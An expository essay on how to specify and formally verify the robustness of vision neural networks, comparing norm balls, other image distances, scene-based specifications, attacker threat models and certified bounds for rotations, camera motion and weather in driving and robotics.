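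The Euclidean norm leaves more room for the camera movement. If the values of the two photographs differ by 0.3 (root mean square), the photographs are 520 apart and the balls around them meet at a radius of 260. The moving edge changes the image by less than 260, but the shadow and the nightfall change it by more.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) verified small networks that steer a simulated car. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, they object that once a ball is wide enough to include the same road at night, it also includes pictures that could never come from a camera. They conclude that proving something about such a ball reveals nothing about the conditions a car actually drives in. I think their conclusion is slightly too strong. If a verifier proved the whole ball safe, the proof would also cover the night image, just as the arm's guarantee covers forces that reverse a million times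 a second.

In practice, the proof fails, and the counterexample may be an image the camera could never capture. The engineer would learn nothing from it about driving at night.

### Images in the ball with a different right answer

A norm-ball specification requires the network to give the same label to every image in the ball, so it assumes that the correct label is also the same throughout. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. If the network is confidently wrong about a photograph, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for every nearby image.

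Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the opposite problem, in which the photograph's label is right but a neighbour's is wrong. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program searched for the nearest digit of another class, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% agreed on a new one.

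At a maximum-norm radius of 0.4, the program changed the label of 37% of its digits, and the researcher working by hand changed 88%. At 0.3, the program changed 21% and the researcher changed 26%.

They then tested a network proven to classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly at radius 0.4. On the hand-altered digits, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof contains no error, because the network kept its original label as guaranteed, but people labeled the altered digits differently.

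Training for robustness made this worse. Among the program's digits that people labeled differently at radius 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label in 33% of cases, and a network adversarially trained for that radius gave it in none.

A radius of 0.4 is 102 brightness levels, far more than anyone uses for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks had become robust over balls that large. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem on CIFAR-10 at a radius of eight levels. Attacks had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and the language model GPT-4 tried to label these attacked images. The researchers judged an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, the network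 and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the image look like another class.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, which still leaves most of its failures unexplained. The study is also small, all three people were members of the research team, and the exact count of invalid images depends on the rule for validity. Even clean 32 × 32 photographs are hard to recognise, but the people were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked versions, so poor resolution alone can't account for the result.

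Two changes of the same Euclidean size can also differ in whether they alter what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which a change of size 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible. The same problem arises with any photograph of a small object, such as a distant pedestrian seen by a car's camera, because covering the object changes few pixels.

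### The case for keeping the ball

The norm ball is still used despite these objections because it is exact. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, states the whole requirement in a few lines, including the condition that every value of the changed image stays between 0 and 1. Anyone with the network, the test images and a value for ε can repeat the check without having to judge whether a shadow looks natural.

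A shared set also lets researchers compare networks. Hu and colleagues could compare theirs with eight earlier designs on CIFAR-10 because everyone had used the same photographs and radii. If each laboratory had chosen its own version of realistic fog, the accuracy figures would have depended mostly on how thick each laboratory made the fog.

Supporters can also argue that robustness within a small ball is a minimum requirement. A change of one level per pixel value is invisible and does not turn a mug into a bowl, so a classifier that changes its answer is hardly robust. This argument is convincing if an attacker can edit the image file, but weaker for a camera on a robot arm because, as Brau and colleagues note, small worst-case perturbations rarely occur by chance. Tramèr and colleagues also found that training networks to pass such a test, even for a radius below 0.1, made them more likely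 than ordinary networks to miss real changes from one digit to another.

A certificate over a small ball is good evidence that a system resists one kind of attack, and a fair way to compare methods. But its radius is a poor stability margin, because a buyer can't tell from it how much fog or camera movement the system can tolerate.

### Replacing the ruler

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, might work better than pixel differences. It is the least work needed to rearrange the light in one image to match the other, where work is the amount of light moved multiplied by how far it moves. If the total brightness of each image is 1, the distance is the average number of pixels the light has to move.

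This unit is easier to picture than a Euclidean length. If a white dot on a black background moves by one pixel or by 100 pixels, the maximum norm is 1 and the Euclidean norm is 2.45 in both cases, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 pixel in the first case and 100 in the second. A small camera movement therefore gives a small Wasserstein distance, as it should.

Changes in lighting are harder for the earth mover's distance to handle. It requires both images to have the same total brightness, so every image must first be rescaled to a common total. After rescaling, a photograph at half brightness is at distance zero from the original, which understates the difference, while a street lamp that comes on in one corner may add a large distance because light has to be moved across hundreds of pixels.

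A Wasserstein ball can also contain images with different correct labels. Suppose a pale pedestrian contributes 1% of the light in a photograph. Spreading that light over the surroundings, 50 pixels away on average, removes the pedestrian, and the resulting image is at a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.5 from the original. Shifting the whole scene by one pixel gives a distance of 1, so any ball large enough to include the shifted image also includes the street without the pedestrian. The ball is also harder to check, because its general description needs a variable for the flow of light between every pair of pixels. A one-megapixel image has 10^12 such pairs, although a limit on how far light may travel would remove most of them.

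Perceptual distances are learned from data. A well-known example, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), passes both images through a trained network and compares its internal activations instead of the pixels. Its designers fitted the weights in this comparison to people's judgements of which images look alike. Such a distance can be small for a slight shift and large for a heavy blur, even when the shift changes the pixel values more.

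The distance is now computed by a neural network, which has the weaknesses that the guarantee was supposed to deal with. An attacker can search for an image that looks different to people but that the measuring network places close to the original, so the ball includes an image it should leave out. An attacker can also make an invisible change that produces a large distance, so the ball leaves out an image it should include. A verifier would have to bound both the classifier and the measuring network at once. The verification contest's 2026 format can express such a specification, but the proof is harder and covers only distance as that network measures it. The radius also has no unit, so people can't picture a perceptual distance of 0.2 as they can picture 400 g hanging from a cord.

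Tramèr and colleagues prove a more general limit. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. Anyone who had such a distance could classify every new photograph correctly by comparing it with one example of each class and choosing the nearest. Building a perfectly aligned distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier, and an engineer who had one would not need to certify any other classifier.

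For a stability margin, the distance only has to ensure that no label changes within the chosen radius, not rank every pair of images correctly. A cruder distance might be enough for some tasks. Confirming this requires showing people images almost that far from the original and asking what they see, and people can label only a few thousand of them.

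## Which images a guarantee should cover

An engineer could describe the images that matter directly instead of measuring outwards from one photograph. Chakraborty and Bansal remark that not every array is a valid picture, so the engineer could start by keeping only the valid ones. But "valid" has several meanings, and each leads to a different guarantee.

### Five sets of images

Take a car whose camera photographs a stop sign on a clear morning, and whose software must decide whether to stop for it. The manufacturer promises that the system works in daylight, in one town, with a well-maintained camera. An attacker can put things on or beside the road but can't touch the car or its software. Five sets are easy to confuse:

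- *All pixel arrays* are all lists of values within the permitted range.
- *Recordable images* are those that some real camera could produce, of any scene.
- *Expected images* are those that this car's camera will produce under the declared operating conditions.
- *Same-answer images* are those for which a careful person, looking only at the image, would still say "stop".
- *The attacker's images* are those that this attacker could cause the camera to record.

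The tutorial for Vehicle uses the widest meaning. It requires only that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so random static is included. This set suits claims that don't depend on what the picture shows. For example, an engineer can guarantee that the steering command never exceeds 30 degrees by capping the output. The set is too large for most other claims. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) notes that admitting every bounded input makes it difficult to prove anything useful about a network that interprets images.

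All the images in this table are pixel arrays, and between them they separate every pair of sets:

| Image | Recordable | Expected | Same answer | Attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard with squares one pixel wide | no | no | no | no |
| Screen held before the lens, showing an empty street | yes | no | no | no |
| The same sign at night | yes | no | yes | no |
| One dead pixel in the sky | yes | yes | yes | no |
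| Lens glare from a low sun, hiding the sign | yes | yes | no | no |
| Poster of a road, hung over the sign | yes | no | no | yes |
| Small sticker on the edge of the sign | yes | yes | yes | yes |

No camera could record the checkerboard in pure black and white, because the lens spills some light from each white pixel into its black neighbours. If someone pasted a small patch of the checkerboard into the sky of the original file, the edited image would still have the same answer, but no camera could have recorded it. An attacker who can edit files is therefore not limited to images that a camera could record.

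Some of the entries are open to dispute. The dead pixel is an expected image only if "well-maintained" allows for a slightly worn sensor. The glare is harder to place, because the sign is still there and the car should still stop. If the right answer depends on the street rather than the image, the glare belongs in the same-answer set. But then no classifier that uses only single images can meet the guarantee, though a system that also uses images from the previous few seconds might.

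Ordinary streets also contain pictures of other things. The security paper *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) mentions pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs. Images of such shirts are expected even without an attacker. The printed sign's pixels may match those of a real sign, but the car shouldn't obey it. A poster of a road on the back of a lorry is a similar case.

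The set of images that should get the same answer has no sharp boundary either. *Comments on Sejnowski's "The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence"* (2020) gives the example of a letter O that turns into a Q through a series of tiny changes, so the answer has to change at some point. In another example, the same mark is a B between letters and a 13 between numbers. The answer also depends on the task. Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, generate difficult scenes for training robots. They keep the original answer when only the weather or background changes, but suggest using a route planner to get a new one when the altered scene requires a different path.

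### A screen in front of the lens

Excluding the images that no camera could record removes almost all possible arrays, at least by count. Most colour cameras measure only one of the three colours at each pixel and calculate the other two from neighbouring pixels. If a camera takes a million measurements, each with 4,096 levels, and its processing is fixed, it can produce at most 4,096^1,000,000 images. That is about 10^3,600,000, out of 10^7,200,000 possible arrays.

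Restricting a guarantee to images a camera can record excludes some pixel arrays, but these differ from recordable ones mainly in fine detail, and hardly any subject is excluded. Anyone can hold a screen in front of the lens and display a runway, a flooded street or coloured static. The camera adds some blur and noise and can't reproduce every brightness, but it records the picture. Gilmer and colleagues report that people re-film a television screen to get illegal streams of films and sport past automatic copyright checks.

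The screen also makes the right answer ambiguous. Suppose an aircraft is 4 m to the left of a runway's centreline. Another is 4 m to the right, but a screen in front of its camera reproduces exactly what the first one sees. Both cameras record the same image x. If the true positions are p₁ and p₂, every pose estimator f satisfies

max(|f(x) − p₁|, |f(x) − p₂|) ≥ |p₁ − p₂|/2

so it must be wrong by at least 4 m in one of the two cases. A better network wouldn't help, because the image doesn't contain the missing information.

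An engineer will want to exclude the screen, but any rule about pixels that excludes it also excludes the real runway. The rule has to refer to the situation instead, for example by requiring that nothing is covering the lens. Chakraborty and Bansal's notation allows for this by writing an image as I = S(x, E), where x is now the state of the robot and E is everything outside it that affects the view, such as buildings, weather and time of day. A guarantee can then cover a set of states and environments, each with its own right answer.

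Engineers can also enforce the exclusion with a locked camera housing or a second sensor. Gilmer and colleagues cite a phone that checks a depth map of the user's face as well as a picture. A depth sensor on the aircraft would detect a flat object a few centimetres from the lens, whatever it displayed.

### Does a specification presuppose the solution?

The most general objection to specifying images is that it is circular. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) write that of all the arrays that are technically images, "few of them make sense, and one cannot describe which ones". They add that anyone who could read the number and positions of pedestrians from an image without mistakes would already have solved the problem. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) similarly argue that if programmers could define a stop sign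 in pixels, they could write the detector without machine learning.

For a runway, the argument runs as follows:

1. A complete specification must pick out exactly the arrays that show a runway.
2. To pick them out exactly, one needs a rule that decides whether any given array shows a runway.
3. That rule would be a perfect runway classifier.
4. A complete specification therefore presupposes the solution.

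*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes this difficulty as a lack of vocabulary. A logical formula can contain the word "pedestrian" only if something connects that word to arrays of pixels. The paper calls the problem of making this connection the grounding problem.

The set of images doesn't always have to be exact, because a guarantee can cover more images than it needs to. Suppose the only requirement is that the car brakes whenever a stop sign is in view. An engineer could require it to brake for every image with a reddish patch above a certain size. This rule is short, and it covers all the stop signs as long as none has faded to grey. However, the car would also brake for red vans, which is annoying and sometimes dangerous.

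If the car must not brake for vans, the enlarged set has to contain every stop sign and no van. A rule defining that set would separate signs from vans perfectly, which is the classifier's own task, so the definition is circular again.

Let X(p) be the set of images admitted for position p, and suppose a pose estimator's estimate must be within e of p for every image in X(p). The sets for two positions can overlap if the positions are no more than 2e apart. With a tolerance of 1 m, for example, the specification can admit the same image for two positions 2 m apart. If the sets overlap for positions further apart than 2e, the inequality from the screen example applies and no estimator can meet the requirement.

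**Does defining the set require a rule for recognising its members?** Here the argument is weakest, because one can also define a set by how to produce its members. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. Similarly, a graphics program can draw a runway from a known position without being able to recognise one. Girard-Satabin and colleagues use this to write a specification of the form

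for every scene s in S, Φ(s, f(g(s))) holds

where g is the simulator that draws the scene, f is the network, and Φ states that the output is acceptable for that scene. The right answer is part of s, so nobody has to find the pedestrians in the image. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, agree that "classifies pedestrians correctly" cannot be specified formally in terms of images. They start instead from a car's distance to a lane marker and its angle, and train a network to draw the view.

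The drawback is that the guarantee covers only the images that g can generate. Whether a real camera's images are among them is an empirical question that the proof doesn't address. The problem of recognising the scene also returns if the aircraft has to check, while taxiing, that the guarantee covers the image it has just recorded, because it would have to find a scene s from which g generates that image.

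**Would the rule make the classifier unnecessary?** A rule can be accurate but far too slow for a moving car, such as asking a panel of people. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) based a requirement on human judgement in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They had about 2,000 people recognise cars in photographs altered in eight ways, including blur, frost and changes in brightness. They scored each alteration from 0, for changes that are invisible or improve the picture, towards 1 as the quality falls. From the results for frost, they concluded that a network's accuracy should not drop for changes scoring up to 0.84.

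This gives a limit that people can meet, but the requirement compares average accuracy on altered and original photographs, so a network could pass and still fail on particular frosty photographs that everyone can recognize. A guarantee for every image would also cover images that nobody has looked at.

Xie and colleagues replace the people with a second network, trained only to recognise stop signs. The specification requires the driving network to slow the car whenever the second network detects a sign. Verifiers can check this specification, and the researchers tested the approach on traffic signs and handwritten digits. But if the second network misses a sign under snow, the certificate doesn't cover that sign. The researchers recommend training the second network on different data so that the two networks are less likely to share mistakes, and suggest that a regulator could supply it.

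A cruder rule might only reject images that don't belong, without having to label the altered ones. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that this is no great saving when an attacker has altered the images. Suppose a detector labels a clean photograph correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within a distance ε of it. One can turn it into a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2:

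- If the detector accepts the altered image, use its label.
- If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

Tramèr showed that a detector that works against all changes up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2. Given an altered photograph, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of it for one the detector accepts, then returns that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the clean photograph is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε from the clean photograph, so the label is correct. The search may take too long to be practical, but the classifier needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than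 any known at the time. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

The circularity argument therefore holds for an exact definition in pixels that has to separate runways from everything else. It doesn't rule out a guarantee that starts from a description of the scene, which is usually the more natural way to say where a machine will work.

### Weather and attackers

The right set also depends on what causes the perturbation. An attacker searches for images that fool a network, whereas weather and wear produce them only by chance. Suppose a sticker on a stop sign fools the network in only one position in a million. A football fan and an attacker could produce the same set of images, but the fan's sticker will almost certainly be harmless, while an attacker who can work out the position needs only one sticker.

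Rare failures can matter even without an attacker. A car's camera that records 30 images a second takes a million in about nine hours. If one image in a million caused an error, independently of the others, the car would make roughly one error per nine hours of driving. Real errors would be less evenly spread, because successive images are similar.

Control engineers often plan for the worst case even when nobody is attacking. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, describe control as a game in which the environment chooses the disturbances and sensor noise to make the machine unsafe. Planning for the worst case wasn't overly cautious for the well-damped robot arm, because the worst force was an ordinary steady push. It can be overly cautious for a camera, because the worst image in a set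 may be one that weather almost never produces. Yang and Ozay also note that fooling the vision software doesn't always endanger the machine. A car fooled into passing an obstacle on the left instead of the right may be just as safe.

When there is an attacker, the engineer needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker may want one particular error or be content with any. Some know every weight in the network, while others can only submit images and see the result. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five degrees of freedom in the choice of image, and looked for a realistic example of each:

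| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with a change that nobody can detect | none found |
| A given image with any change that keeps its content | an illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Any image that looks unsuspicious | a disguised face, with guards watching |
| Any image with the required content | an advertisement in a spam email |
| Anything at all | a picture or object that unlocks a stolen phone |

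Well over fifty papers on defences had assumed that an attacker's changes are undetectable or nearly so, usually by limiting them to a small norm ball around a randomly chosen photograph. Gilmer and colleagues argue that few real attackers would accept this restriction. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every classifier. Wind also knocks signs over, so designers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

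Researchers tested how much a norm-ball defence helps against an attacker who only has to keep the content. They took the best defended network for MNIST digits, trained to resist maximum-norm changes of up to 0.3, and altered only background pixels, well away from the ink. People could still read the digits, but the attack succeeded on every one. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, after a median of six attempts.

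An attacker can even leave the images unchanged and submit ordinary ones until the network makes a mistake. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary images make this easier. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, took a different view of how to weigh the two kinds of accuracy. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, use them repeatedly and carry them over to other networks. The choice of defence should also depend on how often attackers appear. If a defence lowers ordinary accuracy by a and raises accuracy under attack by b, it improves the overall average when the share of attacked images exceeds

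a/(a + b)

A loss of 3 percentage points and a gain of 39 would give a threshold of 7.1%, the figure the paper reports for one defended network. Few cars meet an attacker that often, but a system that filters uploaded images might.

Recent papers also question whether attackers usually know the network's weights. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls attacks that require the weights unrealistic against most deployed systems, because companies keep the weights secret. It considers the greater threat to be an attacker who trains a substitute network on similar data, finds images that fool it, and uses them on the real system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies software for detecting computer network intrusions, cites the observation that there is no concrete evidence of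 a real intruder using calculations on a model's weights to escape detection. That observation comes from a different field, though, and successful intruders have little reason to publish their methods. Secrecy also protects a company less if it builds its product on a publicly available vision network.

Buyers could understand a security guarantee stated in terms of an attacker's access and budget. Manufacturers of safes already state how many minutes a safe resists an attacker with a given set of tools. The manufacturer of a stop-sign detector might similarly guarantee that nobody with ten minutes at the roadside and €100 of materials can make the detector fail without hiding the sign. But the guarantee would be hard to keep up to date, because once one person has found a pattern that works, others can print it for almost nothing.

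## Perturbations described by physical parameters

Engineers can make many of the images they care about from a photograph they already have. A program can twist the photograph by 3 degrees, darken it or add fog, and a few numbers describe the change. Let T(x, p) be the image that the program makes from the photograph x when those numbers are p. Such a family of changes is called a parametric perturbation, and the robustness specification becomes

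for every p in P, f(T(x, p)) = f(x)

where P is a range such as −3° to 3°. The limit is now in degrees, so a buyer can compare it with how far a camera bracket might slip.

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) measures the size of a change by its parameters rather than by pixel differences. The norm ball is then the special case in which every pixel value has its own parameter. For a one-megapixel colour photograph, the norm ball has 3 million parameters, while a rotation has one.

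The correct output is usually known too. A mug is still a mug after the camera rotates about its viewing axis, so a classifier's label should stay the same. For a pose estimator, rotating the camera by p changes its roll by p and leaves the other five pose parameters unchanged, so the specification can require the estimate to change in the same way. The range of rotations still needs some care, because a 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9.

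Even with one parameter, trying many values is not enough, because a network can be right at 30° and at 30.00009° and wrong somewhere in between, as Mohapatra and colleagues point out. Shifts by a whole number of pixels are easier to check because there are only finitely many. On CIFAR-10 photographs, their program tried the shifts it needed in about a second per image.

### Putting the change inside the network

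To let a verifier work with a range of p instead of a range of pixel values, Mohapatra and colleagues write T as extra layers in front of the classifier, with the photograph built in as constants. For a change of brightness b and contrast c, each pixel value v becomes

min(max((1 + c)v + b, 0), 1) = ReLU((1 + c)v + b) − ReLU((1 + c)v + b − 1)

The right-hand side is an ordinary network layer, so existing verifiers can process it.

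Suppose a classifier labels an image "mug" if pixel a is brighter than pixel b, and that a = 0.6 and b = 0.5. Brightening or darkening both pixels by the same amount, up to 0.1, never changes the label, because the difference stays at 0.1. But a norm ball of radius 0.1 also contains the image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, which the classifier labels differently. Unlike the ball, the extra layer keeps the information that both pixels change together.

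The gain is large in practice. For one CIFAR-10 network, Mohapatra and colleagues first converted a change in lightness into a pixel ball, and could certify an average change of only 0.00043 on a scale from 0 to 1. The extra layers raised this to 0.047, and splitting the range into pieces and checking each one raised it to 0.244. A search found actual errors at an average change of 0.263, so the certified average could not have risen much further. They tested only whether each image could change to one randomly chosen wrong label, which is easier to rule out than a change to any wrong label.

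### A twist of one degree

Changing the brightness of an image changes each pixel's value smoothly, but twisting the image moves the pixels. Most pixels in the twisted image correspond to points between the original pixels, so a program has to interpolate their values. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, averages the four nearest pixels and gives the closer ones more weight.

If a white cable one pixel thick runs horizontally through the centre of a black photograph, twisting the camera by 1.15° moves the cable by two pixels at a point 100 pixels from the centre. The pixel that the cable crosses halfway through this movement has a value of 0 at the start, rises to 1 at 0.57°, and falls back to 0 at 1.15°.

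A verifier that uses linear bounds needs one straight line below this curve and one above it. The lower line is no higher than 0 at both ends, so it cannot be above 0 in the middle, which makes the lower bound useless. The same happens at the neighbouring pixels. The verifier's set therefore includes an image that no twist can produce, in which this stretch of cable has vanished, and a network that has to detect cables will fail on it.

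Cutting the range at 0.57° solves the problem here because the curve is almost perfectly straight on each side. But the number of cuts needed grows with the number of pixels the picture moves across. A 1° rotation moves the corner of a 28 × 28 pixel image of a digit by a third of a pixel, and the corner of a 1,000 × 1,000 pixel photograph by 12 pixels.

Mohapatra and colleagues found that they would need about 40,000 pieces to get good results for rotation, which is too slow if the verifier starts afresh on each. They reduced the cost by sharing most of the calculation among 100 pieces at a time. These are their average results for three networks:

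| Images | Certified in one pass | Certified after splitting | Smallest failure found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.63° | 46.2° | 51.4° |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.006° | 14.8° | 37.5° |
| German traffic signs | 0.04° | 31.5° | 33.4° |

Better bounds cannot completely remove the need for splitting. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every weighted average of them. Averaging a minus sign with a copy turned by 90° gives a grey plus sign. Such a verifier therefore can't certify in one pass that a network recognises minus signs at every angle, unless the network also classifies the grey plus sign as a minus.

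Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, get tighter lines by treating the whole transformation as one function instead of bounding each operation inside it. Their program, DeepG, works on one pixel at a time. In their example, a digit rotates by up to 45° (0.785 radians):

1. DeepG computes the pixel's value at five random angles. It is 0.98 at 0.1 radians and 0.44 at 0.7 radians.
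2. It fits the highest straight line that stays below all five points on average, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ for an angle φ.
3. The line may still be too high between the points. DeepG limits how fast the pixel can change, and uses this to show that the line is never more than 0.10 too high.
4. It lowers the line by that amount, to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a guaranteed lower bound at every angle.

Using linear bounds on each pixel, DeepG certified 87.8% of the MNIST test images for rotations of up to 30° either way, compared with 7.1% when each pixel had only a fixed minimum and maximum. For shifts of up to two pixels in both directions, the figures were 77% and 0%. On a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons, DeepG certified 91.1% of images for rotations of up to 2°, taking almost nine minutes per image.

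*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces each straight line with two joined segments. For the cable, this makes the upper bound almost exact but doesn't help the lower one, because the verifier can only use shapes that bulge outwards. With rotations of up to 10°, the share of MNIST digits certified for one network rose from 20% to 48%. The gain was much smaller when the range was already split into pieces. For a combination of rotation and shear on CIFAR-10, Batten and colleagues certified 66% of images, compared with 54% for DeepG, but they attribute all but one percentage point of that gain to a better verifier.

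Speed now matters more than tighter lines, since a fast method can make more cuts. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced DeepG's repeated searches with fixed formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once, and they report speed-ups of up to 526 times. The researchers, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

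### When the camera moves through a room

Rotating a photograph is a good model of a camera that rolls about its own axis, except at the corners, where the program has to fill in missing pixels. Moving the camera sideways is harder to model, because nearby objects shift more than distant ones. If a camera has a focal length of 800 pixels, a sideways movement of 5 mm shifts a mug 40 cm away by ten pixels and a wall 4 m away by one. The movement can also reveal things that were hidden behind the mug, which no formula can recover from the original photograph.

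If everything in view lies on one flat surface, a camera movement changes the image by a known formula, a homography. This is the kind of distortion that makes a square floor tile look like a trapezium. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives linear bounds on pixel values for this case, applies them to a runway classifier, and finds it vulnerable to camera motion. Runways, road markings and traffic signs are flat enough for this approach, but it does not cover scenes with more depth, such as most kitchens.

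For other scenes, researchers need a three-dimensional model. MetaRoom is a collection of indoor scenes stored as dense clouds of coloured points. A program can project the points into a camera at any position, keeping the nearest point at each pixel. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* bounds each pixel's value over a range of camera movements by dividing the range finely enough to catch every change in that value. It reports less computation than a method based on randomized smoothing, but only for small movements.

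The range of camera movement is very small in the version that Hanjiang Hu of Carnegie Mellon University and four colleagues proposed for the verification contest. A network has to recognise 20 kinds of object while the camera moves forwards or turns. Ladner and colleagues give ±0.00001 as an example of the range. If the unit is metres, the camera moves by at most a hundredth of a millimetre, and the arm's harmless 5 mm displacement is 500 times larger. The contest version also gives each pixel a separate minimum and maximum, which discards the information that the pixels change together. This makes the problem easy to state in a standard format, but it makes the proof looser than necessary.

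Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, deal with scenes in which objects move separately. They cut a picture into a background and several objects, each with a mask that marks its pixels. In Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links, the first link rotates about a fixed point. The second link rotates too, but also travels with the end of the first. DeepG bounds the pixels and the mask of each link, and a verifier recombines them by the rule

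pixel = mask × object + (1 − mask) × whatever is behind it

The verifier then bounds the controller's command and the arm's next position, and the bounds on position determine the range of images at the next step. This gives a closed-loop guarantee for a range of starting angles, such as 45° to 50° for the first link.

Estornell and colleagues tested this on a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and Acrobot, with images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. At the largest size, bounding the images for one step took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. The bounds were useful for several steps but grew looser with each one. They also tended to be looser for larger images, but this may be partly because each image size had its own controller.

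These scenes are simple drawings with a known state behind each picture. In a photograph, the mug casts a shadow on the table and is reflected in the kettle, so moving only the mug's pixels would give the wrong image.

### Steering through fog, night and low sun

Ghalan and colleagues do not model the change. Their networks turn an image from the CARLA driving simulator directly into a steering command. They trained two networks for each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial with tighter corners. The clear-trained network's training data covered only clear conditions, while the mixed-trained network's data also included fog, night and low sun.

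At regular points along each road, the simulator rendered two frames from exactly the same camera pose, one clear and one in the chosen condition. The family of images is the straight-line blend between them:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_condition − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1

At s = 0 the image is the clear frame, and at s = 1 the condition is at full strength. No pixel moves, and each pixel value is exactly linear in s, so the interpolation problem does not arise. The only looseness comes from the network, and the researchers reduced it by dividing the range of s into 16 sub-intervals. On the arterial they did this at 133 poses, which required 2,128 small proofs for each network and condition.

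They also needed to know how much steering error is too much. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m on each side of a centred car. If the steering is off by a constant angle Δδ for T seconds, a car with speed v and wheelbase L drifts sideways by about

y = v²T²Δδ / 2L

The car travels at 8.94 m/s (20 mph), its wheelbase is 3.005 m, and T is 1.85 seconds. One degree of steering error therefore moves it 0.79 m, and the 0.668 m budget allows 0.84°. The network outputs steering commands as fractions of 70°, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

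The verifier compares this tolerance with the bias, which is how far the condition shifts the network's steering command from its command in clear weather, averaged along the road. It grants a certificate if the bias stays within the tolerance for every choice of strengths, where the strength is chosen separately at each pose.

On the highway, the certificates matched the test laps in all six cases that involved fog, night or low sun. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had chosen T by looking at when cars on this highway began to leave the lane. They do report that the verdicts stay the same if T varies within a window of a factor of 1.7. The arterial is a better test, because they used the same T there without refitting it. In four cases on that road, the worst strength was well below full. The biases below are multiples of the tolerance, so anything beyond 1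 in either direction is too much:

| Network and condition | Bias at full strength | Worst bias at one strength | Worst bias if strength varies by pose | Test laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, fog | 0.69 | 1.01 (s = 0.41) | not needed | left the lane |
| Clear-trained, low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 (s = 0.60) | not needed | left the lane |
| Mixed-trained, fog | within 1 | within 1 | 1.179 | stayed in lane |
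| Mixed-trained, night | within 1 | within 1 | −1.210 | stayed in lane |

Both clear-trained cases would have passed a check at full strength alone. The test laps took place at full strength, where the calculated bias was within the tolerance, and nobody drove at the intermediate strengths. Half-strength fog therefore can't explain why a car left its lane in full fog, although Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases. The fog result is also very close to the limit, since the worst bias would be within the tolerance if T were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85.

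The averaging may have hidden the real cause. If the steering error is three times the tolerance along a quarter of the lap and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.75 times the tolerance, which passes. Yet by the study's formula, the car would cross the line after about 1.1 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues chose the average because judging by the worst frame rejected networks that drove cleanly, but an error sustained for a few seconds lasts longer than one frame and less than a full lap, so neither measure is suited to it. A drifting car also sees the road from positions that are not among the 133 poses.

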